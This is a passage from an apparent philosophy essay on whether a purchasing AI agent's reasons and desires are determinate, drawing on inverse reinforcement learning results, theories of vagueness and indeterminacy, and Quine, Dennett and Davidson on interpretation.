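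Independent facts about what the agent finds more likely would also fix the probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the philosopher James Joyce added a relation of comparative confidence to Jeffrey's theory and showed that only one probability function fits both this relation and the preferences, if they obey suitable axioms. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* proves a related result for a more standard decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Richard Bradley obtained the same uniqueness by letting agents have preferences about "if" statements as well.

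An interpretivist who uses Joyce's solution has to explain what makes it true that the agent is more confident of one thing than another. The manager can ask the agent, and it may answer that a fall and a rise are equally likely. That answer is good evidence if the agent uses "likely" in its usual sense, which the interpreter can check in cases where nothing good or bad is at stake. Engineers might also look for the agent's confidence in its activations, but an interpretivist who relied on activations would again give up her neutrality.

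### Opposite goals, same behavior

Jeffrey's theory assumes that the agent's preferences are perfectly consistent. An interpreter who allows for mistakes has many more interpretations to choose from. Armstrong and Mindermann studied this freedom in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Their setting was inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to infer an agent's goals from its behavior.

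In their model, a reward function R scores every action in every situation. A policy π specifies what the agent does in every situation. A planner p turns the reward function into a policy, and includes all of the agent's biases and errors. The observer knows the whole policy and looks for a planner and a reward function such that

p(R) = π.

Any reward function at all can fit, because the planner might ignore it and produce π regardless. The agent might also be competent in reverse. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

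(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Suppose the purchasing agent always buys the cheapest boxes. It may want low prices and be good at getting them, or it may want high prices and always choose the worst option by that standard. Either kind of agent would place the same orders from every possible list of offers.

### Why simplicity is not enough

The obvious remedy is to choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself, because adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy.

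Some useless pairs come very close to this limit. One has a planner that always follows π and a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another has a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 for the action π prescribes and 0 for any other. If the shortest program for the policy took 10,000 bits, each of these pairs might take only 50 more.

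For a human, the intended pair is probably longer, because it has to separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already includes these prices, but the intended pair must also specify how far each one differs from what the person really wanted to pay. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that this makes the pair longer. They support the conjecture with evidence that people's judgments about rationality depend on their culture and on how the question is worded.

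The purchasing agent might be simple enough that no other pair is shorter than "wants low prices and chooses well". But the opposite pair, "wants high prices and chooses badly", needs only two extra minus signs, so simplicity gives no real reason to prefer the intended one. One could invent a programming language in which the intended pair was very short, but only by deciding beforehand which pair was right.

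Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and the observer cannot learn them from observation alone. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must already share some such assumptions.

### What reward-learning theory has proved since

Most methods avoid the problem by assuming a particular planner, such as one that always chooses the best action or one that chooses better actions more often than worse ones. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out which reward functions remain possible under three common assumptions, and how wrong each assumption can be before it leads to false conclusions about the reward.

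Some freedom remains even if the assumed planner is right and the observer knows what each action leads to. We can assign any number h(s) to each situation s and change the reward to

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + β × (average h of the next situation) − h(s),

where β is the weight the agent gives to the next step compared with the present one. Suppose that β is 1, and that h is 5 while the agent has a contract with X and 0 otherwise. The agent now gets 5 extra points for signing a contract and loses 5 for ending it. Over any period that begins and ends without a contract, the total is the same as before. An agent that loves signing contracts and hates ending them can therefore behave exactly like one that doesn't care about either.

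*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a result from 2002 that, for a standard model with a known β, this is essentially the only freedom left. More data from the same environment cannot remove it, but an observer can learn more by changing the environment. If X began to reject half of all signed contracts, the agent that loves signing might sign again and again, while the other would have no motive to. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports a proof that two environments are enough to determine the reward, apart from an added constant, if the actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. But no change of environment would expose the agent that wants high prices and always fails.

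Rawat and Rust also explain how researchers infer beliefs. In one study, researchers assumed that professional tennis players want to win, and used their serves to estimate what they think their chances are when serving in different directions. Economists more often assume that people's beliefs are accurate, and use their choices to infer what they want. In each case, researchers have to assume something about either beliefs or desires to infer the other, much as Davidson's interpreter relies on charity about beliefs to discover meanings.

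Even when we know a perfectly rational agent's goal, its behaviour can leave its beliefs open. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its current patients. Bellot and colleagues ask which it would choose for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a healthy level. They give two models of how the treatments work, and the AI might have learned either one. Both imply success rates of 40 and 60 percent for current patients, and the same results at each level of blood pressure. For patients on the new drug, the first model implies rates of 20 and 80 percent, so the AI would choose the second treatment. The second model implies 80 and 40 percent, so it would choose the first treatment. Bellot and colleagues also prove under what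 conditions an observer can rule out a choice in a new environment. In this example, she cannot rule out either treatment.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for data in which someone repeatedly chooses between two options. In its model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing X over Y is

attention × (reward of X − reward of Y) + default,

where the default is a push toward one option whatever the rewards are. If the agent chooses X 90 percent of the time, the logarithm is about 2.2. With an attention of 1, X may be better by 1 with a default of 1.2, or worse by 1 with a default of 3.2. If we rule out defaults and negative attention, X must be the option with the higher reward, but we still cannot tell how much higher. Further choices of the same kind would not help. If the default comes from X's place at the top of the list, however, the engineer can expose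 it by changing the order.

### What charity rules out

An interpretivist will reply that many of these interpretations violate the principle of charity. Interpreting the agent as wanting high prices makes it as irrational as an agent can be, while interpreting it as wanting low prices makes it perfectly rational. Lewis's constraints also exclude the first interpretation, since buying the cheapest boxes would serve nothing the agent wants. For an interpretivist, charity is part of what it is to have beliefs and desires, rather than a guess about hidden facts. She can therefore accept everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove and still say that the agent wants low prices.

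This is a good reply to the extreme cases, but charity requires only that an agent be largely rational, and people disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, in which people disagreed about the rational choice and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Suppose the purchasing agent pays 3 percent more for a supplier it has used before. Charity may not settle whether to interpret the agent as wanting only to save money but being too cautious, or as also valuing reliability.

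Jeffrey's transformation is harder to rule out because both interpretations make the agent perfectly consistent. But charity also requires the interpreter to ascribe beliefs that fit the agent's evidence. If the agent has seen records in which X's price fell as often as it rose, the interpreter has good reason to prefer the interpretation on which the agent considers a fall and a rise equally likely.

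The transformation can also produce strange beliefs about the agent's own choices. In an example from *probability is real and value is complex*, a traveler chooses between two paths. In one possible world, the left path leads to a golden city (value 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In the other, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). Before the transformation, all four combinations of world and path have a probability of 0.25, so her choice is no evidence about which world she is in. After it, with c = 0.5 as in the price example, the probability of the world with the golden city is 0.67 if she goes left and 0.29 if she goes right. She goes left on either interpretation, but only the new one makes her choice evidence about where the paths lead. A charitable interpreter would want a reason to ascribe such a belief.

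She still cannot determine c exactly. With c = 0.02, the probabilities of a fall and a rise in X's price would be 0.255 and 0.245. The agent's evidence is unlikely to exclude such a small difference, and the manager could safely ignore it.

### More than a change of scale

Davidson's comparison with temperature fits some of these transformations better than others.

| Change to the interpretation | Where the choices stay the same | What else changes |
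|---|---|---|
| Values become aV + b | Everywhere | Only the numbers |
| Jeffrey's transformation with c other than 0 | Everywhere the theory applies | Which events the agent thinks are more likely |
| Points for entering a situation, taken back on leaving it | In the observed environment | What the agent would do if its actions had other consequences |
| Opposite goal and opposite planner | Everywhere | What would satisfy the agent |

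One could also treat Jeffrey's transformation as a change of scale, with probability and value as two parts of a single measurement. The two interpretations agree even after the agent learns something new, if it updates its probabilities in the standard way. But anyone who takes this view must deny that there is a fact about whether the agent thinks a fall in price is more likely than a rise, unless something besides its preferences settles it. This is a much bigger concession than denying that there is a fact about whether water "really" freezes at 0 or at 32 degrees.

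Reversing a goal is even less like changing its scale. Suppose the company builds a second agent to help the first achieve its goal. Doubling every number in the reward function should not change what the helper does, but reversing the signs should make it look for the most expensive boxes it can find.

Neither model determines which of two desires the agent acted on. The price-first and side-by-side networks have the same policy, so every pair of planner and reward function that fits one also fits the other.

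## Whether the indeterminacy lies in knowledge, language or the world

Someone who knows the purchasing agent's whole policy may still be unable to say whether it ordered from X because X was cheaper. Barnes and Williams (2009), in *A theory of metaphysical indeterminacy*, use the neutral word "indefinite" for everyday cases like this, such as whether a man with thinning hair is bald, and then ask what the source of the indefiniteness is. The source is epistemic if there is a fact about the agent's reason that we cannot know, semantic if words like "because" and "reason" are too imprecise to give the question a single answer, and metaphysical if the indefiniteness is in the world itself.

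The readings are easiest to compare when the engineers have already measured everything inside the network. Suppose the agent gave X a probability of 0.99 on Tuesday. The probability drops to 0.60 when the engineers suppress the price features, to 0.90 when they suppress the emissions features, and to 0.98 when they suppress the features for X's place in the list. Everyone agrees that price was one of the agent's reasons and that list order was not. The manager takes the answer "because it was cheaper" to mean that price was the only reason. She is right if a drop of nine points is too small to make emissions a reason as well.

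### A cutoff nobody can know

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that vague words have exact boundaries, so there is a precise number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. On this view, there is also a precise drop in probability at which a consideration becomes a reason. If that drop is 12 points, emissions were not a reason and the agent's answer was true.

An engineer who correctly guessed that the cutoff is 12 would not know that it is. The cutoff depends on how people use the word "reason", and if they had used it slightly differently, the cutoff might have been 8, and she would have made the same guess and been wrong. Williamson holds that a belief that could so easily have been false is not knowledge.

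No experiment can remove this kind of ignorance, whereas an engineer who hasn't yet read the value of a unit in the network can go and read it. By accepting such ignorance, Williamson can keep ordinary logic, in which every claim about the agent's reasons is either true or false. Many people find it hard to believe that there is an exact cutoff. Williamson thinks the cutoff depends on usage in ways too complicated for anyone to trace. That may be so, but it gives us no independent evidence that a cutoff exists.

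### Sharpening the word "reason"

On the semantic reading, which the philosopher Kit Fine developed, a vague word has many admissible sharpenings, which are exact meanings that fit all the clear cases and respect the logical connections between words. A claim is determinately true if it is true on every sharpening, determinately false if false on every sharpening, and otherwise indeterminate. This method is called supervaluation. The table applies it to Tuesday's order with three possible cutoffs.

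| Smallest drop that makes something a reason | Price was a reason | Emissions were a reason | Price was the only reason | Price was the only reason, or emissions were one too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | True | True | False | True |
| 10 points | True | False | True | True |
| 20 points | True | False | True | True |

Price was determinately a reason, but it is indeterminate whether it was the only one. The claim in the last column is true on every sharpening, although neither half of it is true on every sharpening. Because price had the larger effect, no admissible sharpening counts emissions as a reason without also counting price.

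Lewis treated vagueness in a similar way. Nobody can say exactly where the Australian outback begins. Lewis thought this was because there are many regions with exact borders, and nobody has chosen one of them as the official meaning of "outback". He did not conclude that the outback itself has blurred edges.

"Because" can also be made precise in more than one reasonable way. Consider an agent that checks prices first and chooses X without ever checking emissions. If "because" refers to what influenced the choice inside the network, the agent chose X because of its price alone. X's lower emissions also count as a reason if we follow Ward and colleagues' definition of intention.

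If the semantic reading is right, the manager needs a decision, because another experiment would not settle the question. Her company could rule that, for its audits, a reason is anything with an effect of at least 10 points. Price would then be the agent's only reason on Tuesday, but only because the company chose that threshold.

Barnes and Williams explain that standard supervaluation has to give up a familiar rule of proof once the language contains the word "determinately". The rule lets us conclude that a claim's opposite is true when the claim leads to a contradiction. The claim "Price was the only reason, but not determinately" can't be true on every sharpening, because if its first half were, its second half would be false. The rule would then let us conclude the opposite, "If price was the only reason, it was determinately the only reason." But this is false at a cutoff of 10 points,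 where price is the only reason, because price is not the only reason at a cutoff of 5 points.

One can avoid this by saying that a single sharpening is correct, although our usage doesn't determine which. Williamson objects that it is then unclear what "determine" means. A correct sharpening that we can't discover from our usage is much like the unknowable cutoff in Williamson's own view.

### An unsettled world

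We can test whether some indefiniteness comes from the world by imagining that our words are perfectly precise. If the question would still be open, and not just because we are ignorant, then at least part of the indefiniteness is metaphysical. Tuesday's order does not pass this test, because the question has an answer once we fix the cutoff at 10 points or any other number.

Barnes and Williams illustrate metaphysical indeterminacy with Fred, a fetus at an intermediate stage of development. They suppose it is indeterminate whether he has the mental capacities that would make him a person. On their view, he either is a person or isn't, rather than being "sort of" a person, but it is metaphysically indeterminate which. We can picture this with two complete and precise descriptions of the world, one in which Fred is a person and one in which he is not. Neither description determinately misrepresents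 anything.

Barnes and Williams do not explain indeterminacy in the world in terms of anything deeper. They regard it as a basic feature of reality, as some philosophers regard the passage of time. Lewis, among others, doubted that the idea makes sense. Barnes and Williams answer that even young children can recognize indefinite cases, so everyone already has the general idea of indeterminacy, and we need only add that its source is the world and not our words or our ignorance. In *Response to Eklund*, they acknowledge that the philosopher Matti Eklund found this defense unpersuasive.

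The definition seems intelligible, but it is hard to see how it could apply to the purchasing agent. Every weight and activation in a digital network is a definite number, so nothing about the network itself is unsettled. Someone who still holds that the agent's desires are unsettled would have to explain why this is a feature of the world and not of the word "desire".

Jessica Wilson has a different account of metaphysical indeterminacy, on which something can have a general property, such as being colored, without having exactly one specific version of it, such as being scarlet. It may have none, or there may be too many candidates. *Quantum metaphysical indeterminacy* (Calosi and Wilson 2018) applies this account to quantum mechanics. On many interpretations, a particle that passes through a screen with two slits has no precise location until a detector registers it. For Barnes and Williams,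 it would be unsettled which precise location the particle has, whereas for Wilson it is simply true that the particle has a location but no precise one.

The quantum cases favor Wilson's account. On the standard interpretation, a theorem by Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker shows that we cannot consistently assign a precise value to every measurable property of certain systems. These systems then have no complete and precise descriptions, so their indeterminacy can't be a matter of which one is correct. Calosi and Wilson argue that an account requiring such descriptions also has trouble with several other interpretations of quantum mechanics.

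A purchasing agent could be in a state like the one Wilson describes. Suppose the company's software combines price and emissions into a single grade and shows the agent only that grade. The agent then chooses X for its merits, but not for its price or its emissions in particular. It seems simpler to say that the agent had a definite reason, X's high grade, which was less specific than the manager expected, though one could also call the reason indeterminate in Wilson's sense.

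### Quine's missing fact and Dennett's two patterns

Quine's claim that there is "no fact of the matter" about translation does not fit any of the three readings well. His claim isn't epistemic, because he denies that there is a hidden fact to know. He doesn't think the world is unsettled either. On his view, there are facts about temperature because the motion of molecules fixes them. If the physical facts don't fix whether "gavagai" means "rabbit", there is no further fact for the world to leave unsettled. The semantic reading comes closest, but Quine's problem would remain even if every word in two rival translations were precise.

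Dennett's view does not fit them either. If two interpretations of the agent tied, as Brown's and Jones's did for Ella, Dennett would say that both patterns are really there in the agent's orders and that an observer may choose between them on practical grounds. Nothing is hidden from the observer, and the word "wants" need not be especially loose.

The table compares what each view implies if it is indeterminate whether price was the agent's only reason, using "indeterminate" in that view's sense. For Wilson, the table uses the example of the single grade.

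| View | Could more evidence settle it? | "Price was the only reason, or it wasn't" | Is the report "because it was cheaper" wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williamson | No, although there is an answer | True, because one half is true | Perhaps, but nobody can know |
| Fine and Lewis | No, but a decision about words could | True, though neither half is determinately true | Neither determinately right nor determinately wrong |
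| Barnes and Williams | No, even if our words were exact | True, but the world doesn't settle which half is | The world doesn't settle this |
| Wilson | Yes, by showing that no specific reason exists | True, because the second half is true | Yes, because it is too specific |
| Quine | No, even with all the physical facts | True in each translation | It may be right in one translation and wrong in another |
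| Dennett | Sometimes, if one pattern turns out to be much better | Each pattern gives its own answer | It may fit one pattern and not the other |

All of these views therefore allow the manager to say that either price was the only reason or it wasn't, at least once she has picked an interpretation. But the philosopher Hartry Field has developed a logic in which such claims can fail, and Barnes and Williams note that someone who believes in metaphysical indeterminacy could adopt it.

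She should be more careful about saying "it was the price or the emissions," which is an ordinary claim about the agent, not a law of logic. It is false if the agent chose X because X came first in the list, and arguably false if the agent saw only a grade. On the semantic reading, it is determinately true only if every sharpening counts at least one of the two as a reason.

### Did Quine find only underdetermination?

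If Chomsky was right, Quine gave us no reason to go beyond the epistemic reading. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Chomsky accepted that different theories can always fit the same data. But nobody concludes from this that there is no fact about tables or trees. We say that one of the theories may be true even if we can't tell which, and Chomsky saw no reason to treat translation differently.

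Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy, rather than dismissed it. A complete theory of the physical world would leave no question about tables or trees, but two translators who both accept that theory could still disagree. The indeterminacy of translation, Quine wrote, "withstands even … the whole truth about nature." So the translators' disagreement can't be explained by a physical fact that one of them has overlooked.

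Each of them is right about some purchasing agents. An analyst who has only a record of orders can't tell the price-first network from the side-by-side one. This is the kind of underdetermination Chomsky had in mind, because an engineer can resolve it by reading the units. For Tuesday's order, the engineers already know every activation and every effect, but they could agree on all the physics and still disagree about whether a drop of nine points is enough.

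Quine's reply depends on what "the whole truth about nature" includes. Chomsky considered language part of nature, so he could say that a theory that leaves out what people mean is incomplete. Williamson could add that people's use of the word "reason" is also a physical fact, and that it may fix a cutoff nobody can work out. To rule this out, Quine needs his narrow view of which facts bear on meaning, a view Chomsky did not share.

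### Deeper facts

Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, argues against the belief in "deeper facts", the idea that something inside the agent must settle what it meant or wanted, even if we never find it.

The most natural candidate is a sentence in an inner language that states the agent's intention. Dennett replies that an inner sentence is one more text to interpret, though he grants that it could still help. In one of his examples, Paul writes "GRAND LEGS—SEIZE OURS!" just before falling into a coma. Researchers who can read his brain discover that he was trying to write French and meant "Large legacy—sixteen bears!" His rich uncle had left him sixteen dancing bears instead of a fortune.

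In other cases, looking inside doesn't help. Dennett once umpired a baseball game and had to rule on a close play at first base. He jerked his thumb up, which means "out", while yelling "Safe!" When the players asked which he had meant, he could not say. He decided the word should count, since he had much more practice speaking than making umpires' signals. But anyone else could have reasoned the same way. Dennett then imagines that a brain scan finds both intentions, each written in the appropriate place. The researchers would be no better off than biographers who find two contradictory entries in a novelist's diary.

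The purchasing agent could make a similar slip. It might write "ordering from X" in its message to the manager and enter supplier Y's code on the form. Engineers might find one internal state that matches the message and another that matches the form. Dennett discusses robots whose internal states specify their purposes. He would first ask what the robot ought to have meant, given what it is for, and then ask its designers. Their answer is evidence, but it may be out of date if the robot has changed in ways they did not foresee. Nobody, including the designers and the robot, has privileged access to what the robot meant.

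This is a strong argument against the claim that an inner sentence must always settle the matter, but a weaker one against causal facts. An engineer can learn that switching off the price unit stops the order without reading the unit as a statement about the agent's intentions. She does have to interpret it to call it a *price* unit, as Friedman and Duede stressed. But once she and her critics agree on the label, whether the unit made a difference is an ordinary experimental question. Dennett's argument therefore bears more on what the agent's states are about than on which of them produced the order.

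### Whether consciousness makes human reasons different

Quine accepted that his conclusion applies to everyone's own language. If nothing settles whether a stranger's word refers to rabbits or to parts of rabbits, nothing settles it for an English speaker's "rabbit" either. Searle (2010), in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person*, first published in 1987, objects that English speakers know they mean rabbits and not rabbit parts. He concludes that if a speaker's behavior is the same either way, there must be more to meaning than behavior. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Blackburn and Hans-Johann Glock also objected that Quine's view conflicts with people's authority about what they mean.

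Quine can agree that a speaker knows that "rabbit" refers to rabbits. Nimtz (2005) points out in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* that Quine treats such statements within one's own language as trivial. An outsider who reinterprets the speaker's word "rabbit" also reinterprets it in that statement, and the statement stays true. This shows that the speaker's knowledge, put into words, does not rule out the other interpretation, but it doesn't show that the knowledge consists only of the words. The speaker also seems to know the difference between thinking about a rabbit and thinking about its ear, and Searle is right that it would take a very good argument to make anyone give that up.

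Defenders of phenomenal intentionality, such as the American philosopher Terence Horgan, explain where this knowledge might come from. They hold that, for at least some conscious thoughts, what it is like to have the thought fixes what it is about. On this view, thinking that a rabbit is nearby is a different experience from thinking that a rabbit part is nearby, and an interpreter who knew everything about someone's behavior could miss the difference.

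If they are right, an agent with no conscious experience lacks one of the things that make human thoughts determinate. Any definite meaning its word "cheaper" had would come from people. This would be an asymmetry between people and networks, but only if the networks are not conscious, which we may not be able to tell from their behavior alone.

But the asymmetry concerns what thoughts are about, and the manager wants to know which desire moved the agent. Suppose consciousness fixes the content of both of Alice's desires, so that she definitely wants to see her assistant and definitely wants to send e-mail. It still doesn't follow that she went to her office because of one desire in particular. She may have a strong sense that she went to see her assistant, but Adrian had an equally strong sense that he gave Betty money to help her, and he was wrong. Self-deception like his is also good evidence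 against the view that acting for a reason has a feeling of its own that never misleads.

Which state produced an action might be more definite in a network without consciousness than in a conscious person. Suppose a price-first network has no conscious experience, and it is indeterminate whether its price unit represents the cost of the boxes or the figure on the price list. It is still definite that this unit produced the order and the emissions unit did not. Alice's thoughts might have definite contents even though nothing in her brain separates the influence of her two desires.

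### Where Davidson stands

Commentators disagree about which reading Davidson accepted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he denied that indeterminacy means there are no facts about meaning, and describes his indeterminacy as only an epistemological problem. Nimtz holds that for Davidson, as for Quine, there are no facts about what names refer to or what predicates apply to, and that the thesis is not a claim about knowledge. Eelink (2014), in *Davidson on belief, truth, and the sceptic*, takes a similar view of the dispute over color words, holding that even an interpreter who knew everything could not find out whether the speaker has an unusual concept or a false belief, because there is no fact about it. Eelink still considers Davidson a realist, because Davidson held that truth does not depend on what anyone can verify and that most of a speaker's beliefs are true on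 any correct interpretation.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Davidson thought there are facts about what a speaker means and believes, namely the pattern that all correct interpretations describe. He denied that there is a further fact about which of these interpretations is the right one. His comparison with temperature scales shows why the word "epistemological" is misleading here. Someone who knows a temperature in Celsius doesn't also have to discover whether it is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit. She isn't ignorant of anything, so Davidson's account of indeterminacy is not an epistemic one like Williamson's.

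Nimtz also argues that Davidson should have found much less indeterminacy. A reinterpretation like the one that shifts "Rome" a hundred miles south keeps every sentence's truth value, but Davidson thought that the causes of our words help to determine their meaning. In the circle of suppliers, the reinterpretation makes each name refer to the next supplier along. But a change in X's price causes the agent to write new sentences containing the name "X", while a change in the neighbor's price usually does not. If causes matter, the name refers to X rather than the neighbor. Putnam could reinterpret the word "cause" too, but causes themselves, like Lewis's natural properties, are supposed to be part of the world rather than more words.

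Nimtz concedes that some choices between interpretations may remain open. For instance, "tiger" might refer to tigers or to their surfaces, since both are present and have similar effects. Similarly, the name "X" might refer to a company or to its sales office. The manager can tolerate this indeterminacy.

Davidson held that motivating reasons cause the actions they explain. He said that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything about a speaker's meanings and beliefs, but he did not say this about causes. So he could accept an epistemic reading of the manager's question even though he rejected one for the dispute about blue emeralds. If the agent clearly had both desires, one of them may have caused the order without anyone being able to tell which.

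### What an interpretivist can mean by an unknown reason

Interpretivists who don't share Davidson's causal view will find the epistemic reading much harder to accept. Suppose we extend Byrne's formula from beliefs to motivating reasons, so that the agent acted on price if and only if an ideal interpreter would say so. If she has all the relevant information and still can't decide between price and emissions, there cannot be a reason hidden from her, because on this formula her judgments always match the facts about the agent's reasons.

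An interpretivist can still say that the *manager* doesn't know the reason. The manager has seen fifty orders, whereas the ideal interpreter also knows what the agent would have done with every other list of offers. There is a definite fact, for example, about whether the agent would have dropped X as soon as a rival undercut it by one cent, and the manager can discover it by giving the agent such an offer. Much of what people call indeterminacy in language models may be ignorance of this kind.

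She could also borrow from Williamson. Suppose two interpretations of the agent predict its orders equally well, but one is slightly shorter and the other makes the agent slightly more rational. There might be an unknowable truth about exactly how to weigh brevity against rationality, and therefore about which interpretation is best. This is consistent with the formula if the ideal interpreter knows the exact weights. But interpretivists usually describe the ideal interpreter as an improved version of an ordinary one, and an ordinary interpreter could not learn the weights from more information about the agent. The ideal interpreter would therefore probably decline to choose, in which case the agent's reason is indeterminate.

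The remaining option is to be an interpretivist about beliefs and desires but not about which of them led to an action. On this view, the best interpretation of the agent's behavior determines that it wants to save money and to cut emissions. Whether one of these desires produced Tuesday's order is a question about causes inside the network, and it may have an answer that nobody has found. This view keeps much of interpretivism, and it lets the manager say that the price-first and side-by-side networks acted for different reasons. But its account of motivating reasons is no longer neutral about inner workings. It also assumes that each desire corresponds to something in the network that can have effects of its own, which Ramsey and colleagues denied for Network A.

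Anyone who takes this option should expect unknown reasons to be more common in people than in networks, because an engineer can rerun Tuesday's order with the price unit switched off, but nobody can send Alice back to the moment she left for her office and remove one of her desires.
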